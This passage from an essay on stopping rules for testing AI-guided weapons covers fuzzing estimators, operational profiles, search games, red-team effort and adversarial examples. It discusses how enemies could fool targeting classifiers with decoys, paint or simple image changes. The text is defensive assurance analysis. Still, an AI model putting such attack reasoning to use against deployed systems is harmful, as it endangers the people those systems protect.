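These calculations assume that every test comes from the same distribution, but many automated search tools use earlier results to choose later tests. Greybox fuzzers, which feed software large numbers of varied inputs, keep the inputs that reach new parts of the program and vary them further. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call the resulting error adaptive bias. The chance of discovering a given fault rises during the search, so estimators built for a fixed distribution substantially underestimate the remaining risk. An engineer who relies on them may stop the search orders of magnitude too early.

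For example, a tool searching for failures in a weapon might detect erratic tracking at dusk and begin to try more dusk scenarios. Its chance of hitting a pocket there might rise from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100. Most of the outcomes counted so far predate the change, so the estimate describes the earlier search. Böhme's *STADS* (2018) had reported that the estimates performed well even with an adaptive fuzzer, but the 2021 analysis is better evidence on this point because it addresses the bias directly.

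Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, show that estimates of the remaining risk can be too high, which wastes testing time, or too low, which leads testers to stop too early. With independent tests, the usual estimate tends to be too high because a single test can enter many new pieces of code at once. In their illustration, the hundredth test raises the number of pieces seen exactly once from 4 to 1,021, which gives an impossible "probability" of 10.21. They instead count the tests that contain at least one such piece, which gives 3/100. On real programs, this change cut the time wasted by stopping too late to about a seventh. With adaptive fuzzers, however, one existing estimator was too low by a factor of at least 100 on all eight programs they tried. Another existing estimator and their own were too high, on average by a factor of between 10 and 100.

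Even a perfect estimate from an adaptive search would give the chance that the search finds something new, which has no fixed relation to L. Testers who want to find pockets of failures with an adaptive search and also support the bound need a separate random sample from the profile.

### Selected scenarios and simulators

Developers of self-driving cars have a similar problem, because they prefer testing selected dangerous scenarios to driving millions of ordinary miles. Many judge their progress by coverage, such as the share of all combinations of road type and weather they have tried. Zhao and colleagues, who argued for a statistical foundation in 2025, object that even full coverage does not give a probability of failure. They argue that the stopping rule should depend on how much residual risk, measured by L, the assessors will accept.

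Selected scenarios can still contribute to such a figure. If testers divide the scenario space into classes, L is the sum of θᵢQᵢ, where θᵢ is the probability of failure within class i and Qᵢ is that class's share of actual use. If a weapon fails on 5% of sorties in a class that makes up 0.2% of use, that class adds 1 in 10,000 to L. Testers can run any number of tests in a class without distorting L, as long as they draw scenarios within the class in realistic proportions or correct for how they chose them.

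A simulator adds another source of error. Zhao and colleagues propose checking whether simulated and real tests give similar failure rates. In their invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The developers want 95% confidence that the two estimates differ by less than two percentage points. They get only 83%, so they have to run more simulations or improve the simulator.

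The check is much weaker when failures are rare. A weapon that fails on 1 sortie in 1,000 has a 61% chance of completing 500 live flights without a failure. Its record would then match a simulator in which it never failed. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say developers also need evidence about the simulator's physical models and the quality of its development.

### What the rule allows testers to ignore

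A test team whose goal was to show that L is below 1 in 1,000 may stop once the weapon has passed 2,995 tests, even if undiscovered failures remain. Those tests would have had a 95% chance of revealing pocket A, the low sun on wet ground in the earlier example. They would also have had a 99.7% chance of missing pocket B, the decoy arrangement that arises by chance on 1 sortie in 1,000,000, but the run would still be a success by the standard of delivered reliability.

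The rule would permit many such pockets. A weapon with 100 separate weaknesses, each as rare as pocket B, has a failure probability of 1 in 10,000. It would pass the test about 74% of the time, and the certificate would be correct, since that probability is a tenth of the limit. But an enemy looking for one weakness to exploit would have 100 to choose from.

More random testing could in principle find pocket B. About three million draws would give a 95% chance of hitting it, and a simulator running one sortie per second could complete them in 35 days. But the simulator would have to reproduce how that decoy arrangement affects the weapon's sensors. The profile would also have to include such arrangements, because draws from a profile without decoys will never find the pocket.

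In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), including two researchers from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, make a serious argument for accepting this limitation. They point out that hardly any trained model can withstand every possible disturbance of every input, so a requirement of perfect worst-case robustness would fail nearly all of them. Because every practical application has some acceptable level of risk, they estimate how often errors occur across the inputs the model will meet in operation. Their argument is persuasive for an underwater vehicle inspecting a structure, one of the uses they have in mind, but less so for a weapon, because an enemy can cause rare inputs to occur often.

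### When the profile is wrong

A force that writes an operational profile before a war must rely on exercises, weather records and earlier conflicts. The weather records will probably be the most reliable, although a war may begin in an unusual season. Exercises take place on familiar ranges with vehicles the force already owns, and data from the last war describe the equipment of that war's enemy. Dong and colleagues found only two earlier works on testing machine-learning components that explicitly used an operational profile, and described the field as still in its infancy. Test teams therefore have little experience of how large the errors in these profiles tend to be.

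Bishop and Povyakalo calculate how an error in the assumed demand profile changes the failure-free bound. In their example, a system passes 3,000 tests divided among five classes of demand, and this result supports a bound of about 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. The rarest class makes up 0.2% of the assumed profile and receives six tests. In service it makes up 10.2% of demands, a density ratio of 51, while the most common class's share falls by the same 10 percentage points. The bound rises to about 40 in 1,000, although the system and the test results are unchanged.

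The reason is that six clean tests prove very little. A system that failed on 39% of demands in that class would still have a 5% chance of passing all six. This uncertainty hardly affected the total when the class was rare, but the class now makes up 10.2% of demands, so it could contribute 4% (39% × 10.2%) to the overall probability of failure.

One response is to add tests to classes whose frequency is uncertain, which makes the profile more conservative. If a class's share might be higher than expected by Δ, Bishop and Povyakalo recommend N × Δ extra tests in it, where N is the original number of tests. In their example, this means 300 more tests of the rare class, and the limit then worsens only to about 2.2 in 1,000. With 300 more tests in each of the five classes, the original limit still holds if no class's share rises by more than ten percentage points. This adds 1,500 tests, half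 the original number.

If planners know only the maximum share of use that any class could make up, testers must run enough tests in each class to support the limit as if that class had the maximum share. With 50 classes, none making up more than 20% of use, a limit of 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence takes about 600 tests per class, or 30,000 in all. This is expensive but possible in simulation, and the expense is reasonable for a weapon that may serve in several theatres.

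Extra tests protect against a change in how often each class occurs. They protect less against a change within a class, because the testers still draw its scenarios in the old proportions. Suppose decoys of some kind appear on 1% of sorties, and pocket B accounts for 1 in 10,000 of those. Adding 300 tests with decoys would have only a 3% chance of finding the pocket. If an enemy favoured that arrangement of decoys, the extra tests would probably not have prepared the weapon for it.

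The other reply is to update the profile while the weapon is in service. Dong and colleagues suggest continuously monitoring the main quantities in a reliability estimate. A force can track how often each scenario occurs without waiting for failures. If a class that should make up 0.2% of sorties occurs three times in the first 50, chance alone would produce that result only about once in 7,000 sets of 50 sorties. Analysts can put the new share into Bishop and Povyakalo's formula to calculate how much of the old guarantee remains. Commanders can then restrict the weapon's use while testers run the missing scenarios.

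Such updates work best for slow changes that somebody can observe. Crews will notice that they are flying more often in rain, but they may miss a new pattern of decoys unless the munition transmits its sensor data and an analyst knows which features to count. An update also comes after the weapon has flown under the changed conditions, so it can limit the number of failures but may come too late to prevent the first ones.

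## When testers may stop if an enemy chooses the conditions

Testers who do not trust the operational profile can leave it out of their plans and assume that the enemy will exploit whichever failure they miss.

*Search Games* (Hohzaki, 2016) traces the mathematics of searching to the US Navy's operations against German U-boats in the Second World War. Koopman, whose work founded the field, calculated how to divide a fixed amount of effort among several places when the searcher knows the probability that the target is in each. Testers who weight failures by likelihood solve the same problem, using each condition's share of expected use instead of that probability. Koopman assumed that the target did not respond to the search. Later researchers let the target choose where to hide, which turned the problem into a game.

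### Testing as a search game

Weapons testing can be treated as a game in which testers divide a fixed number of tests among parts of the reachable set, called cells, and engineers repair every pocket the testers find. The enemy then looks for a remaining pocket and exploits it.

In the standard search game, a hider picks one of several boxes and a searcher opens them one at a time, sometimes overlooking the hider even in the right box. Lidbetter (2025) reviews the main results in *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games*. The searcher's best plan makes the expected search time the same for every box. If one box took longer, the hider would choose it, and the searcher would do better by moving effort there. The hider also has to use every box some of the time, because the searcher would skip a box known to be always empty, and the hider could then hide there without being found. *Computing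 Optimal Strategies for a Search Game in Discrete Locations* (2023) adds that the hider prefers boxes that are slow to search and where the searcher can easily overlook someone.

These games measure the time until discovery, but a test team with a fixed budget cares more about the chance of finding a pocket before the money runs out. Garnaev (2000) describes a game closer to this problem in *Search Games and Other Applications of Game Theory*. The hider picks one of n points, and the searcher divides a fixed total effort among them. Effort z at point i finds a hider there with probability αᵢ(1 − exp(−λᵢz)), where λᵢ determines how quickly the probability approaches its limit, αᵢ, as effort increases. The safest plan makes this probability equal at every point.

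The factor αᵢ is less than 1 and caps the chance of detecting pocket i, however many tests the team runs. A simulator that renders infrared decoys badly would have a low α for pockets involving them. If it were 0.3, no plan that relied on the simulator could guarantee more than a 30% chance of detecting those pockets. To do better, the team would have to improve the simulator or test with real decoys.

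In weapons testing, unlike in these games, engineers leave the pockets by accident, and a cell may contain several or none. The enemy can also choose a cell after the search is over, whereas a hider has to commit beforehand. Testers should therefore search until every cell is equally likely to still contain a pocket, which may take more effort in some cells than in others.

### Two cells

Suppose cells X and Y each contain one undiscovered pocket of failures, and each test in a cell has a 5% chance of hitting that cell's pocket. 99% of expected use falls in X, and the team can run 100 tests.

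Koopman's method puts about 95 tests in X and 5 in Y. After 90 tests in X, the pocket there has only about a 1% chance of still being undetected. Another test in X then lowers the expected failure probability by about as much as a first test in Y, so the team should split the last ten tests equally.

| | 95 tests in X, 5 in Y | 50 tests in each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that the pocket in X survives | 0.8% | 7.7% |
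| Chance that the pocket in Y survives | 77% | 7.7% |
| Chance that at least one survives | 78% | 15% |
| Expected failures in 100,000 sorties, no enemy action | 77 | 385 |

The even split raises the likelihood-weighted risk about fivefold, which is a large increase to accept if no enemy ever looks for the pocket in Y. But it reduces the chance that a determined enemy will have something to exploit from 78% to 15%. It also leads to fewer expected failures once more than about 9% of sorties fall in Y. An enemy could exceed that threshold by luring one sortie in ten into Y, even without knowing where in the cell the pocket lay.

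An even split is safest here only because the two cells are equally hard to search. If each test in Y had a 1% chance of hitting its pocket, the safest plan would put 84 tests in Y and 16 in X, and testers would miss each pocket about 43% of the time. If both cells were equally easy to search but Y had only a one-in-ten chance of containing a pocket, the safest plan would put about 72 tests in X and 28 in Y.

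The game determines how to divide the tests, but testers still have to decide how many to run. They could stop when each pocket has at most a 5% chance of surviving, which takes 59 tests per cell. If there are 100 cells and each hides a pocket, that is 5,900 tests. The enemy would still have a 99% chance of finding at least one surviving pocket. Limiting that overall chance to 5% takes 148 tests per cell, or 14,800 in total. Including more enemy actions in the threat model adds cells, so testers have a strong practical reason to exclude actions that the enemy cannot carry out.

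### A million bugs and one attacker

In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Anderson (2001) argues that a defender may lose to an attacker even with far more resources. He imagines a large program with a million bugs, each of which appears on average once in a billion hours of testing. An attacker can do 1,000 hours of testing a year, and a government defender can do 10 million. Across all the bugs, one appears about every 1,000 hours, so the attacker finds one in the first year.

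Anderson writes that the defender meanwhile finds 100,000 bugs and has a 10% chance of having found the attacker's. His own assumptions give a tenth of those figures. Ten million hours of testing would reveal about 10,000 bugs, or 1% of the total, leaving a 99% chance that the attacker's bug remained undiscovered. He also expects the defender to find it within ten years, but by then the defender would have found only about 10% of all the bugs. Reaching a 95% chance of finding the attacker's bug would take 300 years, so the corrected figures strengthen his argument.

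The defender has to find nearly every bug because the attacker needs only one. This argument assumes that the two search independently, so it is weaker if different people tend to find the same flaws, as some studies of fielded software suggest. It also assumes that any bug is useful to the attacker. Anderson replies that if only 1% of bugs matter for security, the attacker would need about 100 helpers, which is still far less effort than the defender needs.

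Two of Anderson's other solutions are more promising for weapons. A single repair may remove many bugs, as when a new compiler eliminates a whole class of programming errors. In a munition, the repair might be a rule that cancels the attack whenever two different sensors disagree about the target. Engineers can also make the critical part of a system small enough to search thoroughly. For example, a short, separate program that blocks attacks outside a set area has far fewer possible faults than a trained image-recognition model. Anderson doubted that commercial software companies would accept the inconvenience of such designs, but a defence ministry can require them in a contract.

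### The dispute over attack probabilities

Planners could try to avoid the game by estimating how likely each enemy action is and adding the estimates to the profile, but terrorism analysts have disagreed about whether this works. The US Department of Homeland Security calculated risk with a formula that multiplied the probability of an attack by the probability that it succeeds and by its consequences. In 2008, a National Research Council committee criticised the department's use of such methods for biological attacks, and the risk analyst Tony Cox criticised the formula itself. Critics objected, among other things, that the formula ignored correlations between the three factors and did not show how a defender should divide protective spending.

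Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defended the approach in *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk*. They accepted that terrorists may adapt to defences and discussed game theory as a further tool, but considered expected consequences a useful first indicator of risk. They argued that all probabilities depend on what the analyst currently knows, so estimates about terrorists do not differ fundamentally from estimates about machines or the weather.

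Brown and Cox (2011) replied in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that terrorists may react to the defender's estimates. If attackers avoid whatever the defender ranks as most likely, the ranking becomes wrong. If they are unsure what will work and copy the defender's top-ranked attack, even a random ranking comes true. A force can partly avoid both problems by keeping its test plans secret.

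Secrecy does not help with their main example, in which the attackers do their own research. Plan A has a 30% chance of succeeding and plan B has a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people. The defender can reduce the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or from each plan to 200,000. Under the conventional analysis, the defender expects plan B and spends the whole budget on it. This is the better choice if the attackers can learn little, because they will always choose B. Defending only against B then saves 540,000 lives on average, compared with 480,000 if the defender splits the budget. But if the attackers can find out in advance whether B will work, they will choose it 60% of the time and otherwise fall back on A. In that case splitting the budget is better, saving an average of 576,000 lives rather than 540,000.

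Ezell and colleagues are right that a defender cannot plan without some probabilities. Brown and Cox recommend modelling what the attacker might learn and, where that is unknown, choosing the defence whose worst expected loss is smallest. On this point Brown and Cox have the better argument for weapons testing, because a fixed probability for pocket B, the cheap decoy arrangement, becomes useless when the enemy starts experimenting.

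Forecasts of enemy behaviour can still help testers decide which tests to run first. *Search Games with Predictions* (Angelopoulos, Lidbetter and Panagiotou, 2024) studies a searcher who has a tip about the hiding place that may be wrong. Suppose there are ten boxes that are equally quick to search, the tip names two of them, and the searcher never overlooks the hider. Without the tip, the best plan takes 5.5 looks on average. Searching the two named boxes first takes an average of 1.5 looks if the tip is right and at most 6.5 if it is wrong, so following a wrong tip adds at most one look on average.

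The danger is greater when the searcher can look in the right box and still miss the hider. A searcher who fully trusts the tip will keep returning to the same two boxes, and if the tip is wrong, the search will never end. A test team makes the same mistake if it spends its entire budget on countermeasures that appear in intelligence reports.

### Measuring the attacker's effort

A system that nobody attacks can run for years without a breach, so time in service says little about how well it would resist an attack. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) proposed in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* that analysts measure the attacker's effort instead. Effort would reflect money, time, skill and experience, and would include practice on a different system. An enemy without a captured munition might, for instance, try out decoys on commercial image-recognition software.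 If E is the effort needed for the next breach, the system's security is:

R(e) = P(E > e)

This is the probability that the system withstands an attack costing e.

If breaches occur at a constant rate per unit of effort, testers can calculate when to stop. Suppose a red team, a group that plays the enemy, puts in a total effort of T without a breach. By the same reasoning as the failure-free bound, testers can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/T. To show with the same confidence that an enemy who puts in effort e has at most a 5% chance of success, the red team must therefore put in about 58 times e without a breach.

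Littlewood and colleagues were unsure that the rate of breaches would stay constant during an attack. Attackers probably try their best ideas first, which would lower the rate over time, but they also learn from failed attempts, which would raise it. The two effects might roughly cancel out, a question Littlewood and colleagues left to experiments. If attackers use their best ideas first, one long campaign is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of the effort goes into the team's poorer ideas. Many short campaigns by different teams would then be more informative.

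*Towards operational measures of computer security* also raises a more basic difficulty. Engineers can in principle list every input a program might receive, but it may be impossible to list every attack in advance because attackers try to invent new ones. In a follow-up with the same title, Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1995) used two experiments to investigate how to measure effort and reward. Weapons testers would need a common scale for very different kinds of effort, such as a month of programming and a truckload of dummy vehicles.

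### Matching the enemy's budget

One red team's failure to defeat the weapon proves very little, even if the team has the enemy's budget. If half of all attackers with that budget would succeed, a single team has an even chance of failing and making the weapon look secure. The advantage of letting testers stop after one such failure is that the rule would be simpler, and easy to explain and write into a contract.

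The failure-free bound applies here too, with each red team counted as one test. If no team succeeds, the 95% upper confidence limit on an attacker's chance of success is 95% for one team, 45% for five and 19% for 14. A limit of 5% requires 59 teams. Few programmes could pay for that many, so testers who base a claim on one or two teams should state how weak the limit is.

These figures depend on the teams being a random sample of the attackers the weapon might face. Contractors who trained together will tend to try the same things, so ten such teams may provide little more evidence than one. Testers can compensate by giving the teams more than the enemy is likely to have, such as the weapon's source code or its sensor data from each run. The enemy's budget is also a guess, and in a long war the enemy can spend it again every year. Enemies may also share what they learn with each other.

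### The cost of the next discovery

How much protection a larger search gives depends on how quickly new flaws become harder to find. Böhme and Falk studied this in *Fuzzing* (2020) by running two greybox fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs for more than four years of processor time. They estimated the effect of extra machines by rescaling the times at which flaws appeared, rather than by running the fuzzers on thousands of machines. With 512 machines, a fuzzer could find in under a minute what took one machine nearly six hours. But finding each additional flaw in the same period required multiplying the number of machines.

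Their explanation is that a few flaws are common and a great many are extremely rare, so each doubling of the number of tests lets testers find only about as many new flaws as the previous doubling did.

In one of Böhme and Falk's examples, a company uses 100 times as many machines as before, finds five new critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker with 100 times as many machines as the company now has would find at most five more. Böhme and Falk put the chance that an attacker with twice the company's machines finds any at about 15% or less. That seems too low, because five bugs per hundredfold increase is about 0.75 per doubling, which suggests a chance of at least one in two. A tester who has only matched the enemy's budget should not be very reassured that each new bug takes more machines to find.

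Testing far more than the enemy is more useful than Anderson's example suggests. His attacker did a ten-thousandth of the defender's testing and almost certainly found something new, but he assumed that every bug was equally rare. Böhme and Falk point out that their law does not hold in this special case. If the law held exactly, and each hundredfold increase in testing found five more bugs, the same attacker would have only about 1 chance in 10,000 of finding something new, because the bugs it could find would almost always be common ones that the defender had already fixed.

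Testers can check which description fits their weapon better by recording when they find each pocket. If they find as many new pockets in the second thousand hours of searching as in the first, the weapon resembles Anderson's program, and having searched more than the enemy is no reason to stop. If they have to double their total effort each time to find the same number of new pockets, a large advantage in effort is a much better reason to stop.

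All of this assumes that both sides search the same way. Security practitioners commenting on Böhme and Falk's results pointed out that a better search method can reduce the effort of a discovery by orders of magnitude. An experienced tank crew might try, within its first few attempts, a decoy pattern that a simulator would generate once in a billion runs.

AISLE, a security company, argues in *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* that each new AI model makes more software flaws discoverable but also exposes others that earlier tools could not reach. It notes that a decade of continuous automated analysis of the same software is still producing findings, and that brokers' prices for flaws have risen even as tools have improved. A chain of flaws for attacking an iPhone, it says, can be priced at $9 million. AISLE has a commercial interest in discovery remaining valuable, and its examples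 come from software that attackers can copy and test at will. The examples suggest that AI makes any given flaw easier to find but does not end the search.

A test result based on search effort can go out of date even if the weapon doesn't change. Suppose red teams have spent 58 times the enemy's budget without finding a failure, which supports an upper limit of 5% on the enemy's chance of finding one. If a new AI tool then makes each unit of the enemy's effort ten times as productive, the limit rises to about 40%. Testers can use the same tool, but they have to repeat the search. The effect is probably smaller for physical deception, because an enemy still has to build decoys and try them against something that behaves like the weapon. An enemy who has captured a munition and copied its software could do much of that work in simulation.

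### Covering the reachable set

Testers can also use a stopping rule that does not depend on the enemy's effort. They describe the reachable set by the conditions an enemy can adjust and place tests throughout it at a fixed spacing. For a decoy, the conditions might be its distance from the real target, its orientation, its temperature and the gap to the next decoy. Dividing each range into ten steps gives 10,000 combinations, which a simulator running one sortie per second could complete in under three hours. If none of them causes a failure, no remaining pocket of failures can be wider than one step in all four conditions at once.

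This guarantee holds however cleverly the enemy searches, even if the enemy knows exactly where the tests were. It does not give a probability of failure, which is why Zhao and colleagues objected to coverage as a measure for self-driving cars. But testers who want to limit what an enemy can exploit may find the size of the remaining pockets more useful than a probability.

Testers can reasonably stop when the conditions they test are spaced as finely as the enemy can control them, provided they can tolerate the enemy occasionally causing a failure by luck. If soldiers can place a decoy only to within a metre, they cannot reliably create a failure that requires placing it to within ten centimetres. Suppose a pocket of conditions that cause failure is half as wide as the enemy's margin of error in each of four conditions. An enemy who knew exactly where the pocket was would still hit it only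 about once in 16 attempts.

The rule works only if every point in a pocket causes a failure every time. If the weapon fails there only half the time, testers need five runs at each point for a 97% chance of seeing a failure. A long, thin pocket can also lie between the test points and be missed. The number of tests also grows quickly. Halving the spacing in the decoy example raises the total to 160,000. Keeping the original spacing but doubling the number of conditions to eight raises it to 100 million, which would take more than three years to simulate.

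The most serious weakness is that testers have to know which conditions to vary. They can cover the positions of a familiar decoy, but not a trick that nobody on the team has imagined. Even some familiar tricks have too many variations to test affordably. A camouflage pattern, for example, may consist of thousands of patches that the enemy can paint separately. For deceptions of this kind, testers have to search as an attacker would and report how much effort they spent.

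## How likelihood and reachability can be combined

A test team that follows both approaches gets two results in different units. One is a limit on the failure probability under the operational profile, and the other is the amount of effort attackers have spent without success. The team can't tell from either result whether to spend the next month testing on wet ground or against decoys. To decide, planners need to know when the two approaches rank the same pocket first, and they need a common scale for when they don't.

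### How wrong the profile may be

The density ratio, P(s)/Q(s), limits how much damage a wrong profile can do. Let M be the highest density ratio of any scenario, and ε the failure probability under the profile. The failure probability in use is then at most M times ε:

P(F) = Σ [P(s)/Q(s)] × Q(s) ≤ M × Σ Q(s) = Mε, with both sums over all s in F

If planners are confident that no kind of weather will be more than three times as common as the records suggest, a weapon that is allowed to fail on at most 1 sortie in 1,000 needs a failure probability below 1 in 3,000 under the profile. Showing this at 95% confidence takes about 9,000 tests without a failure instead of 3,000.

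Density ratios also determine when the two rankings agree. If one pocket is k times as likely as another under the profile, it will still cause more failures in use unless the other pocket's density ratio is more than k times its own. If the weather keeps every ratio between one third and three, pockets whose likelihoods differ by more than a factor of nine cannot swap ranks. Pocket A, the low sun on wet ground, is 1,000 times as likely as pocket B, the cheap decoy arrangement, so no ordinary error in the weather records will reverse their order. But an enemy who knows of B reverses it, because M is then 240,000.

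For this bound to limit the risk from B to 1 in 1,000, testers would have to show that the probability of failure under the profile is below 1 in 240 million. That takes about 720 million tests without a failure, or 23 years in a simulator that runs one sortie per second.

*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) describes how proofs can reduce the number of tests needed. If engineers can prove that a program works everywhere except in a region with probability w, the total failure probability is w times the failure rate inside that region. If w is 1%, showing that the total is below one in a billion takes 30 million tests inside the region, instead of three billion across the whole profile. The proof holds no matter how often an enemy creates the proven conditions, but the enemy can still steer the weapon into the unproven region.

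The bound is often very loose because it is calculated as if every failure had become M times as frequent. If testers have missed pocket A as well, ε is about 1 in 1,000 and Mε is 240, which tells planners nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. To use the bound, planners must also know M before anyone has found the pocket, and no finite M exists if a decoy arrangement never occurs by chance.

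Testers need far fewer tests if they know which conditions the enemy would choose. If an enemy can produce a kind of decoy arrangement on 24% of sorties, the weapon may fail on at most 1 in 240 of those sorties, and about 720 tests with such arrangements and no failures would show that it meets this limit. Without that knowledge, testers would need about 719 million more tests, because they would have to wait for the decoys to turn up by chance. A single test in pocket B would reveal the problem there, since the weapon always fails in that pocket.

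When the change is slow enough to observe, testers can update the figures instead. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) estimates that a class of conditions with share p of use and t clean tests adds p/(t + 2) to the failure probability. A class that makes up 1% of use and has 98 clean tests adds 1 in 10,000. If its share triples, testers need another 200 clean tests to bring the added probability back to 1 in 10,000. They can keep testing until they restore the old risk level, which may never happen if the shares keep changing, or they can run a fixed number of tests and lower the risk gradually.

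### Random errors and nearby attacks

Likelihood and reachability can also agree because one weakness causes both kinds of failure. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, studied image classifiers under Gaussian noise, which changes each value in an image by a random amount with standard deviation σ. Suppose that the classifier errs on a share μ of the noisy copies of an image, and that the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat. The distance from the original image to the nearest error is then:

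distance = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

Here Φ is the normal distribution function. The distance is 2.33σ for an error rate of 1% and 4.75σ for a rate of one in a million. In an image with 10,000 values, the noise typically has a length of 100σ. So even a classifier that errs on only one noisy copy in a million has an error about 21 times closer to the original than a typical noisy copy.

Random noise spreads over 10,000 directions and moves the image only about σ in any one of them, but an attacker can put the whole change into the direction that leads to the error.

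Real boundaries are curved, and for them Ford and colleagues prove only that at least half of the noisy copies lie within this distance of an error. The theorem does not limit how far the original image is from an error. In their experiments, however, the nearest errors they could find to the original images were mostly about as far away as they would be if the boundary were flat. The largest deviation was in a model trained on attacked images, and that model's errors were farther away.

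A tester who finds that random sensor noise causes errors should expect small deliberate changes to cause them too. These errors are slow to remove, because cutting the error rate under noise from 1% to one in a million only doubles the size of the smallest change that causes an error.

Finding no errors under random noise is much weaker evidence. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) could fool a standard model on 94.2% of the images they attacked. They then tried 2,000 random disturbances on each vulnerable image, each up to ten times as large as the successful attack, and caused errors on only 2.5% of those images. Each image had about 150,000 values, so a random disturbance ten times as large as the attack typically moves the image only a fortieth as far in the attack's direction as the attack does. On images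 with only 3,072 values, the same procedure caused errors on about 41% of the vulnerable ones.

Dong and colleagues combine an operational profile with evidence about robustness. Because they average over the possible disturbances around each input, their method would count most of the images in Sutton's experiment as nearly safe. Averaging is reasonable for natural sensor noise, but it underestimates the risk from an enemy who can choose the disturbance.

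An enemy in the field usually controls only some of the conditions, for example a paint pattern but not how the light falls on it. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) examined noise that is mostly random but confined to a small set of directions, and found that leading classifiers remained vulnerable to it.

Training on noisy images is a poor way to repair a weapon's weakness to small attacks. Ford and colleagues found that it improved resistance moderately, while Sutton and colleagues found no significant improvement on small images and a large loss of accuracy. It can also cause failures in conditions that are likely to occur. In the most severe simulated fog, it reduced the accuracy of one model that Ford and colleagues tested from 51% to 40%. A team that repairs a weapon against small attacks therefore has to repeat its tests in bad weather.

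The geometric result hardly applies to decoys or tactics, because it covers only small changes to an image and a dummy tank makes a large one. It also holds only if the correct answer stays the same, but an enemy who parks a launcher beside a school bus has changed what is in the scene. The cost of these actions depends on plywood, fuel and labour, and testers can't estimate it from the error rate in noise. Testers can look for likely and reachable failures together when the changes to sensor data are small, but for decoys and tactics they need another way to compare the two.

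### One score for both

Let Q(F) be how often the conditions of a pocket occur naturally, D the enemy discovery probability, and G the share of sorties on which an enemy who had found the pocket could cause those conditions. The pocket's combined score is:

V = Q(F) + D × G

If any discovery the enemy makes comes at the start of the weapon's service, this is very nearly the pocket's expected failure rate. Setting D to 0 for every pocket ranks the pockets by likelihood, and setting it to 1 ranks them as if the enemy knew every weakness.

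Pocket A scores 0.001, because nobody can induce it. Pocket B scores 0.000001 + 0.24D, so it outranks A once D exceeds 0.000999/0.24, or about 0.42%. B therefore ranks first if planners believe there is even a 1 in 200 chance that the enemy will find the decoy arrangement. Pocket C, the three simultaneous faults, remains last.

The break-even point moves a long way when the assumptions change. In the table, A still causes one failure in 1,000 sorties.

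| Change to the example | Failures in 1,000 sorties if the enemy finds B | Discovery probability at which B outranks A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 240 | 0.42% |
| Decoys cost ten times as much, so the enemy sets up a tenth as many | 24 | 4.2% |
| Engineers repair B after 50 sorties | 12 | 8.3% |
| Both the higher cost and the repair | 1.2 | 83% |
| Each failure in B does a hundredth of the harm | 240 | 42% |
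| Each failure in B does ten times the harm | 240 | 0.04% |

The table assumes that the enemy spends a fixed budget on decoys. An enemy who weighs cost against benefit may give up instead. If the arrangement works on 80% of tries, it stops being worthwhile once it costs more than 80% of what a failed attack is worth to the enemy. G then drops to zero at that point instead of shrinking gradually. An enemy who wants to cause a strike on an ally's convoy, the danger Senator Gallego raised, would probably pay much more.

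The effect of repair depends on how long the weapon serves. Over 10,000 sorties, A would cause ten failures if nobody repaired it, while B would cause only 12 after its discovery, so the break-even point would rise to 83%. If engineers also repaired A after its first failure, the break-even point would stay near 8%. But A fails only about once in 1,000 sorties, so its failures may look like isolated accidents. An enemy using B would cause a failure about every fourth sortie, and engineers are more likely to notice that pattern if the munitions leave any evidence.

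Late discovery matters less. If the enemy finds B halfway through the weapon's service on average, the break-even point only doubles, to 0.83%.

Planners can add up natural failures across pockets, but they should not add up the enemy's part of the score, because an enemy who loses one trick can switch to the next best. The value of a repair against an enemy is how much it lowers the highest failure probability the enemy can still cause. For example, if a different decoy arrangement would work on 10% of sorties, repairing B would reduce the failures an informed enemy can cause from 24% to 10%, not to zero.

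Testers also can't rank missed pockets directly, because they don't know which ones they have missed. They can score kinds of conditions and multiply each score by the chance that one more test there would reveal the failure. Suppose that every test in low sun on wet ground would expose A, but only one decoy test in fifty would expose B. B is then the better choice for the next test only if D is above about 21%. However, a single test would show whether A exists, and the team could spend the rest of its budget on decoys.

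### What the enemy would choose to do

G depends on what the enemy can do, and a tester can easily assume the wrong limits. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues reviewed research on defending image classifiers in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). They found that well over fifty papers gave the attacker much the same task of making a tiny change to a randomly chosen image. They could not find a real system whose attackers had to keep the changed image indistinguishable from the original. For example, someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down.

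One proposal is to describe an attacker by the inputs it can produce. The most constrained attacker can make only changes that a person would not notice. Others can change anything that leaves the content intact, or produce any input that looks unsuspicious or delivers a required payload. The least constrained attacker can use any input. An enemy painting a tank has to preserve a payload, since the tank must still work. An enemy laying out decoys with no human watching has hardly any constraint except cost. Describing the enemy by these constraints would give testers a concrete way to interpret "realistic and practicable" countermeasures.

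Their own demonstration also worked without subtle changes. They tested a defended model for recognising handwritten digits that had withstood many attempts to fool it with small changes. Drawing a line across each digit at a random angle caused an error after a median of only six attempts. When they altered the background instead, the model got every digit wrong. Testers should probably begin a threat model with the simplest trick that works and add sophisticated ones later.

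One simple attack is to change nothing and wait for an input that the model already gets wrong. An enemy could do this with pocket A by moving vehicles only at dusk after rain. If that raised A's frequency to 2% and the enemy had a 10% chance of noticing the weakness, A's score would rise from 0.001 to 0.003. B would then need a discovery probability of 1.25% to outrank it. Fixing likely failures therefore also removes some of the enemy's options.

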